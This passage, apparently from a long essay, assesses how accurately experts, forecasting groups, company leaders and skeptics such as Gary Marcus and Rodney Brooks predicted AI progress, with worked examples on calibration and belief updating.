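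Even so, the FrontierMath forecasts for later years were far too low. The median expert's 75th-percentile forecast for 2030 was a score of 93%, and AI passed that more than four years early. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, gives a noisier result. Experts made their forecasts in late 2025, and soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level they expected in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, so AI as a whole had advanced by only two problems. With so few problems, luck could easily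 change a score by 12 percentage points. That would not explain the gap between a forecast of 14% and a best score of 53%, or eight problems out of 15.

Panellists seem to have expected progress on METR's time horizon to slow. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. Growth of threefold a year, the pace of METR's measurements before 2024, would have brought it to about 3.2 hours by the end of the year, and the later pace of tenfold a year would have brought it to about 7.5 hours. All three groups gave forecasts near 3.2 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

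The panel also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Growth at the slower of the two past rates would take the horizon from 1.5 hours to eight in late 2027. Measurements of such long tasks are imprecise, so a cautious forecast is reasonable, but the experts' date would require growth well below that slower rate.

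The forecast for AI-assisted work was also too low, but much of that error came from an outdated starting figure, as with AI Digest's revenue question. The institute told panellists that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours in November 2024, but the researchers who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who expected the share to double to 4% by the end of 2025 were predicting faster growth than occurred, since the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% was only about 40%.

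AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which describes an unusually fast path to superhuman AI, underestimated it. The scenario projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### The Millennium Prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move.

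The experts' shorter-term forecasts were close to the base rate. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which implies a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Many panellists who gave low probabilities cited this record. But the record comes from human mathematicians working without modern AI. Anyone who uses it unchanged is assuming that AI will hardly affect the rate for the next five years.

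Panellists who gave high probabilities tended to rely on more specific evidence. They cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, its progress on FrontierMath, and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind. He said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might finish within a year or 18 months. Panellists who gave low probabilities generally ignored or dismissed the statement. They argued that contest problems can be solved with known techniques, while the Millennium problems need new concepts that current AI couldn't produce. The Navier–Stokes solution came from a different company about 20 months after the statement, and it is strong evidence against the claim that current methods could not solve such a problem.

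Some low forecasts may reflect the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. The rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, and several panellists thought this ruled out a positive result by 2027 or even 2030. They might have given a higher probability if they had been asked only whether AI would find a correct proof.

Even people who expected fast AI progress could underestimate its advance in mathematics. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, yet he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people Todd found who had predicted the advance, which Schmidt did in July 2025.

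### Todd's two errors

Todd could compare five of his formal forecasts with events. Three outcomes fell inside his ranges or seemed on course to, and progress on the other two was much faster than he forecast. If his ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel's usually do, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of the five outcomes to fall inside them. His record is therefore compatible with good calibration, although five related questions aren't enough to establish it.

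He traces his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and progress outpaced those forecasts.

Splitting the difference between two trends is a sensible way to choose a single number, but it can hide what the forecaster believes. Suppose an AI's time horizon is one hour and will grow either threefold or tenfold a year. After two years it will be either nine or 100 hours. A forecast of 30 hours, the geometric mean, would be wrong by a factor of more than three in either case. A forecaster who thinks both trends are plausible should give a range that includes both outcomes, then shift it toward one of them as new measurements arrive.

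Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. But if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the same step doubles the score, taking it from 10% to 20%. The table shows what different readings of an initial rise from 2% to 4% in six months imply for the next few years.

| Months from start | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
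|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gains two points every six months | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Score doubles every six months | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% | Impossible |
| Odds of success double every six months | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |

After two years, a forecaster who adds two points each time expects 10%, while one who doubles the score expects 32%. A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so the bottom row doubles the odds instead, which are the chance that the AI solves a problem divided by the chance that it fails. When the odds double each time, the score rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle, and slowly again near the top.

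This mistake matters most when scores are low. FrontierMath's best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to about 41% at the end of the year. Adding the same number of points over the next eight or nine months gives 62%, and multiplying the odds by the same factor gives 67%. Both are far below the 94% that AI reached in September 2026. Todd's scale error can therefore explain forecasts that were too low when AI was solving 2% of the problems, but it explains little of the 2026 gap. He also admits giving too little weight to further acceleration.

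### Who came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and he judges that prediction correct.

There is fairly strong evidence that the public expected less progress than experts. In the panel's first three surveys, the public's median was lower in 71% of comparisons and higher in 21%. The evidence that experts expected more progress than superforecasters is weaker. Experts usually did when the two groups differed in those surveys, but by spring 2026 superforecasters predicted slightly earlier dates for AGI and a clearly earlier date for the eight-hour time horizon. Anyone who still adjusts every superforecaster's forecast toward faster progress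 may be correcting an error that many of them have already corrected.

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders' predictions is that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. In judging these leaders, he compares their public statements, which mostly lack probabilities and precise conditions, with panel forecasts that have both. Vague statements are easier to count as roughly right. The rule is also based on about 18 months of unusually fast progress, so it gives little guidance on adjusting a leader's prediction that AGI is five years away.

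## Individuals and companies that publish dated forecasts

Panels combine many people's forecasts, so some individual errors cancel out. A single forecaster's errors don't, and individuals are often overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, surveyed people about the future of AI, asking for 90% intervals. On some questions the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the answer.

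This kind of overconfidence is visible before a question resolves. If one person expects a score of 20% to 30% and another expects 60% to 70%, at least one of them must be wrong. Calibrated people can occasionally disagree this much, but their 90% intervals miss only 10% of the time on average. In the long run, half or more of the intervals can therefore miss on at most 20% of questions.

Comparing intervals can show that a group is overconfident, but identifying which members are overconfident requires each person's dated predictions and their results. Few people publish enough of either. One exception is the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that publishes forecast dates, revises them several times a year and grades its own predictions.

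### Grading AI 2027

The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any human) by the end of 2027.

*AI 2027* attracted attention partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the earlier scenario a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. The earlier scenario's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people wrote about AI's future in 2021 and readers mostly remember the ones who were right. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it became famous before anyone knew how accurate it was.

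*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are keeping up, and 50% means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI got there in October, after six months, so the pace was about a third.

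| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Central path of the group's model | 104% of the predicted pace |
| Size of the largest training run | Growing | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

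In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, though the figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, the range they preferred, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, including its account of AI assistants that could order a meal or book a trip but attracted few regular users.

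The overall figure also hides a large error in predicting AI's speedup of AI research, which the scenario depends on. The group estimated that this speedup was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Much of the gap arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence, which takes up the scenario's final year, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

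In July 2026 they raised the pace to about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of this increase may not reflect faster progress, because the August grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench. The fuller text of the update also reports clear misses. China had not merged its leading AI projects, and American companies had secured their systems less well than the scenario described. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, a mistake that respondents to the AI Digest survey also made.

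### titotal's critique

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a model that extended METR's time horizons until AI could outperform the best human programmers. In mid-2025 the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of this model. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the AI commentator thezvi praised the critique for its depth and for giving the *AI 2027* authors a chance to respond first.

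The main dispute was about the shape of the curve. The model gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and every later one takes 10% less time than the last. Then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

An AI that starts with a one-minute horizon and one that starts with a one-hour horizon would both have unlimited horizons after 50 months. A curve like this largely determines the date on its own, and titotal argued that the model's version was arbitrary and had no empirical support.

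Eli Lifland, a successful competitive forecaster who built much of the model, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that a graph they had shared did not match a typical run of the model, dropped one of their arguments for the curve, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he kept the curve, arguing that an AI able to do a 100-year task should find a 1,000-year task only a little harder, whereas moving from one-day to ten-day tasks may require new skills. He said that even without the curve, there was more than a 10% chance of superhuman programmers by the end of 2027.

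Another reader objected that the authors had chosen so many of the model's settings by hand that it could support whatever date they already believed in. Lifland agreed that this was a reason to distrust the forecast, but thought the model was still the best available and that publishing it let people see and criticise the reasoning.

Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move his overall forecast much, but later added that it plausibly would. In July 2025 he moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He had already allowed for some mistakes by forecasting superhuman programming in 2030, although the model's output was December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

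### Later dates, then earlier ones

*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the mode, the single most likely year for AGI, but its authors' medians were later. Many newspapers reported that the group expected AGI in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

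The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given over the years. The last row below applies a later change from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
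|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's early forecasts show how dismissing enthusiasts as a group can make predictions less accurate. In 2021 he assumed that people who work on AI tend to expect it too soon, and gave a median of 2060. He moved to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU.

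In December 2025 the group released a new model. Its website showed automated programming in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. 一色 (2026) described this on a Japanese technology site as a delay of about four years. But those dates used Lifland's settings, and many reports compared them with the most likely year in the earlier forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since April.

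The group reversed direction in 2026. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. New measurements suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as Kokotajlo had previously estimated. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for automated programming from three years to one.

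In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that the gain over unaided speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain would double every five months, and that automated programming would correspond to 20 times the unaided speed. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

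The answer is sensitive to both starting estimates. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would move the date to November 2027. If the current speedup is only 1.04 times, the lowest figure from a METR study, the date moves to spring 2030. Kokotajlo was encouraged that this method, the time-horizon method and a third based on revenue gave similar dates. But he chose the settings for all three, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices. His final median was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

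### The November 2026 revision

The largest change followed a METR report on 5 November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR said it would not be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

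Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. By their calculation, AI's contribution was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although it had been one of the scenario's slowest items in February. They concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

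The forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). If both groups were responding mainly to METR's report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

Outsiders can't check much of that evidence because Anthropic removed the most important parts, saying they would help competitors. Mother Jones reports that critics also question METR's independence, since METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access. The estimate is also imprecise. At the low end of METR's range, with progress 1.3 times as fast and AI responsible for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.23 times. That would surprise few people, and it falls within the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected in 2026,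 according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

If METR's central estimate is right, though, the AI Futures Project's model got an important forecast wrong. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's fast settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong but have not settled on why.

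### When revisions are a bad sign

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so moving a date later in one year and earlier in the next does not by itself show that they don't know what they are talking about. As with the researchers' survey dates, the warning sign is a change that the forecaster could have predicted.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

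The proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster's probability is p now and will be q after the next piece of evidence. Because changes are unpredictable, the average value of q is p, which gives

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. The same holds for every later step, so it holds for the totals.

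Suppose Anna gives an event a probability of 50%, lowers it to 20% and then returns to 50%.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20% | 0.09 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 |
| Total | 0.18 | 0 |

She has moved a lot and is no more certain than when she began. She would be overreacting to news if she did this on question after question, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes follow this path, because the two totals only have to match on average. Suppose the first piece of evidence is equally likely to move her to 20% or 80%. From 20%, the second piece has a 40% chance of returning her to 50% and a 60% chance of ruling the event out, so her average forecast after it is still 0.4 × 50% = 20%. She will go from 50% to 20% and back in one case out of five.

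The test therefore works best with many people or many questions. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied it to a national survey of Americans' wage expectations and found that average movement was 5.18 times the average fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain an excess this large.

The AI Futures Project's revisions form only a few series of forecasts about closely related events, so they can't show much. The formula also needs the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, so the project's median dates can't go straight into it. A median can move later predictably without any mistake by the forecaster. For example, if someone gives AGI the same small chance of arriving every year, their median moves back a year for each year that AGI doesn't arrive. Some of the group's 2025 revisions also came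 from correcting errors in a model, not from new evidence about AI.

A stronger complaint is that people could have predicted the November revision. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that many of the people who moved their dates after METR's report were making up for an earlier failure to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Forecasters who trusted these statements would have moved their dates earlier, but it was reasonable for those who distrusted them to wait for an outside investigation, although METR's was only partly independent. thezvi agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people have now moved their dates too far, and puts the chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving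 in 2027 below 50%.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report also produced a date that now looks too late, but other people have traced much of the error to one number. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, using several guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the brain. She then estimated how quickly developers would gain access to that much computation, which gave a range of dates centred on the 2050s.

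The quantity that matters is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can get the same result from half the computation. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would become cheaper. But she assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate is about 200%, which means efficiency triples each year.

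Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times more effective compute than was available in 2020, and that the computation used in training grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, as later measurements found. Reaching that level would take about 18 years with Cotra's figure of 30% for algorithms, and about 12 years with the later figure of 200%.

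Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system, halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow test that researchers were trying to beat would exaggerate progress toward human-level AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have more left to discover, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Her adjustment was reasonable at the time, but it made the estimate less accurate.

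Nobody can score the date itself yet, because human-level AI could still arrive in the 2050s if it needs far more effective compute than Cotra guessed, or something other than compute. But checking a model's inputs can reveal a mistake decades before the date it forecasts. Davidson's 2023 version added AI's contribution to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but kept a similarly low figure for algorithms. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

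### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies see unreleased models and internal measurements, so their forecasts could be better informed than anyone else's. But they rarely state probabilities, and their wording often makes their claims hard to score. The deadlines for three of the best-known claims have now passed.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human", probably around the end of the next year | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
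| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "We may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | A world in which AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed across the industry |

Musk's claim is the clearest failure. "Smarter" is vague, but no AI at the end of 2025 matched the best people across all kinds of thinking. He said "probably" rather than claiming certainty, but gave no number from which to calculate a score.

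Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, so strictly speaking, no outcome could have proved him wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that general-purpose agents struggled to gain users in 2025. Programming agents did much better, and by September Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Whether that counts as joining the workforce and changing companies' output depends on the company.

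Amodei did not say whose code he meant. AI was not writing 90% of the world's new code by September 2025, but in October he said that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. The prediction was wrong if it applied to all programmers, and perhaps slightly late if it applied only to the leading AI companies. The second reading would fit Todd's finding that leaders' six-month predictions usually took six to 18 months to come true. Amodei had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within 12 months, and judging that claim depends even more on whose code counts.

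Some larger claims can't be checked yet. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make the prediction precise enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance. He credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also predicted intermediate steps that people could check earlier.

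Company targets should be treated separately from forecasts, because a company may set ambitious targets when it expects to miss some of them. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) repeats his warning that the company might fail completely at this goal. Altman's date is therefore not a median forecast.

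Company leaders also benefit from sounding optimistic, since a belief that powerful AI is close can attract investors, customers and staff. Their predictions are weaker evidence if they would probably say the same thing even if AGI were far away. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a leader would predict AGI within five years if it really were that close, and an 80% chance if it were not. The prediction is only 1.125 times (0.9/0.8) as likely in the first case, so it would raise a listener's probability of AGI within five years from 30% to about 33%. The same prediction from an outsider with less to gain would be stronger evidence.

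These statements can be informative despite the incentives behind them. Anthropic's claims about the speed of its own research broadly matched what METR later found, and people who had dismissed them as marketing had to revise their views the most. The AI Futures Project also has a stake, because it wants companies to slow down and earlier dates make its case more urgent. In both cases, a record of dated forecasts is more useful than a guess about motives.

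### Scorecards of famous claims

Several websites now keep such records, but most choose predictions by how famous they are. AI Forecast Ledger says its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 entries, one as a hit and four as misses, including the claims by Musk, Altman and Amodei.

A success rate of 20% on widely noticed predictions is weak evidence of how well the people who made them forecast, because predictions attract attention by being surprising, and surprising predictions come true less often. Suppose a company leader makes 80 modest predictions with a 90% chance each and 20 dramatic ones with a 20% chance each. About 76 of the 100 will come true. A scorecard that includes only the dramatic ones will show a success rate of about 20%, even if the leader stated every probability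 correctly.

The grading rules can also differ from the claims. The fourth miss is AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger graded this by whether AI had displaced radiologists, and marked it wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. Those figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether AI could read scans better than a radiologist, which was his prediction.

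The successful forecast was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Winning the bet does not show that he expected this to happen, because a person can reasonably bet on an event they consider unlikely if the odds are good enough.

Choosing the claims before their outcomes are known would remove much of this bias. A scorecard could include every dated prediction in a company's official essays and testimony from a given year. It would also need probabilities, so that a confident wrong prediction lowers the score more than a cautious one.

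## Skeptics' dated predictions and public bets

Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks, two of the best-known critics of AI hype, publish dated predictions and later grade them in public. Their lists therefore avoid the main fault of scorecards that collect famous claims. But people use "skepticism" to mean at least three different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

Some skeptics claim that current methods cannot reach a certain ability, however much companies spend. A single working system using those methods would refute that. Others claim that progress will slow, and testing this requires measuring progress over several years. Many claim only that capable AI will spread slowly through workplaces and daily life, which could be true even if AI beat every expert in laboratory tests.

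The same standard can apply to all three. Only claims precise enough to resolve are graded, and they are graded on the author's original words. A correct prediction is stronger evidence of foresight if well-informed people on the other side expected something different.

### Gary Marcus's yearly lists

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves. Around New Year 2025, he listed 25 predictions for the coming year in *Review of past predictions*: 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

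If "high confidence" meant 90%, a calibrated forecaster would expect about 15 of the 17 to come true, so his count is consistent with good calibration. But it is little evidence of whether he forecast better than his opponents. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, that copyright lawsuits would continue, that power consumption would rise and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Most people who expected AGI by 2030 would have agreed with all four. Four more of the 17 were about the same weakness, that language models and the agents built on them are unreliable.

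Marcus's record looks more mixed when it includes his essays and remarks as well as the lists.

| Made | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | No date or measure |
| January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Hit |
| January 2025 | No system will do more than four of ten set tasks by the end of 2025 | Hit, by his own count |
| January 2025 | AI companies' valuations could well start to fall in 2025 (medium confidence) | Miss |
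| July 2025 | A forecast that AI would soon solve great mathematical problems is "pure fantasy" | Miss |
| Late 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Late 2025 | 2025 will be known as the year of the "peak bubble" | No date for the fall |

He has admitted some errors. He wrote that he was "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round, let alone at a valuation above $150 billion. He also gave himself only partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment.

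Other predictions are hard to grade because they depend on a vague adjective. One of Marcus's main predictions for 2024 was that corporate adoption of AI would be modest. One way to test such a prediction is to ask whether someone who predicted the opposite could also have claimed success. Someone who predicted substantial adoption in 2024 probably could have. The bubble prediction is hard to grade for a different reason, because Marcus added that valuations might rise before they fell, so no rise in 2026 could count against it.

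His claims about slowing progress mostly concern "pure scaling", which means making models larger and training them on more data. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investments of roughly half a trillion dollars. That was true as of February 2025. But anyone who took it, or the "wall" of 2022, to mean that AI's abilities would soon level off was badly wrong, since the time horizons METR measures grew faster after 2024 than before.

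Marcus replies that the gains came from conventional programming that companies have put around their models since late 2023. "Now everyone does it, but nobody wants to admit it," he says in a November 2026 interview, which Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports in Spanish. He counts this as neurosymbolic AI, a combination of neural networks and hand-written rules, which he had recommended in the 2022 essay.

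There is good evidence that the code around a model matters. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, without the model. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the more than 500,000 lines were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model makes a request and the program carries it out. However, the line count doesn't show how much the code contributes to the assistant's ability. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose track of its task, so developers wrote rules for each case. The model now supplies the expertise, while the code manages permissions, tools and memory. This suggests that better models also account for much of the improvement.

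Marcus's narrower claim, that language models would need help from other software, has therefore held up well. But his prediction that neurosymbolic AI would become more prominent was almost certain to come true if every model that calls a calculator or a proof checker counts as neurosymbolic.

### What Marcus said about mathematics

Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, argued that language models don't truly understand multiplication, "no matter how much data you train them on". His evidence was a model with two billion parameters that still made mistakes after training on 50 million records of arithmetic. The result was real, but one small model's mistakes can't show that all later models will fail. The claim is also impossible to score, because someone could say that even a model that multiplies perfectly doesn't "truly" understand multiplication.

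Marcus's clearest miss came in July 2025, when, as Todd reports, he called Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI's advance in mathematics "pure fantasy". The advance came within 15 months. Marcus gave no probability, but the phrase implies a very low one. Most forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, though less emphatically.

By early 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that language models had correctly solved some open mathematical problems, but denied that strong performance on individual tasks amounts to general intelligence. After OpenAI released its large set of results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of synthetic data and the proof checker Lean, "with no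 generality whatsoever".

He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the system's design, training or failure rate, and without those details outsiders can't tell how far the method extends beyond subjects where a computer can check the answer. That doubt is reasonable, but it is a much weaker position than the one he took in July 2025. To make it testable, he would need to name a subject where answers can't be checked automatically and a date by which he expects AI still won't have improved at it.

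### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made his predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. They cover self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight. Most have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, and a few also have a "by" date. The table draws on *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and a mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks).

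| Prediction from 2018 | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts large language models |
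| Conversational agent with long-term context, in wide use | 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from van to front door | No earlier than 2025 | No plausible demonstration by mid-2026 |
| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |

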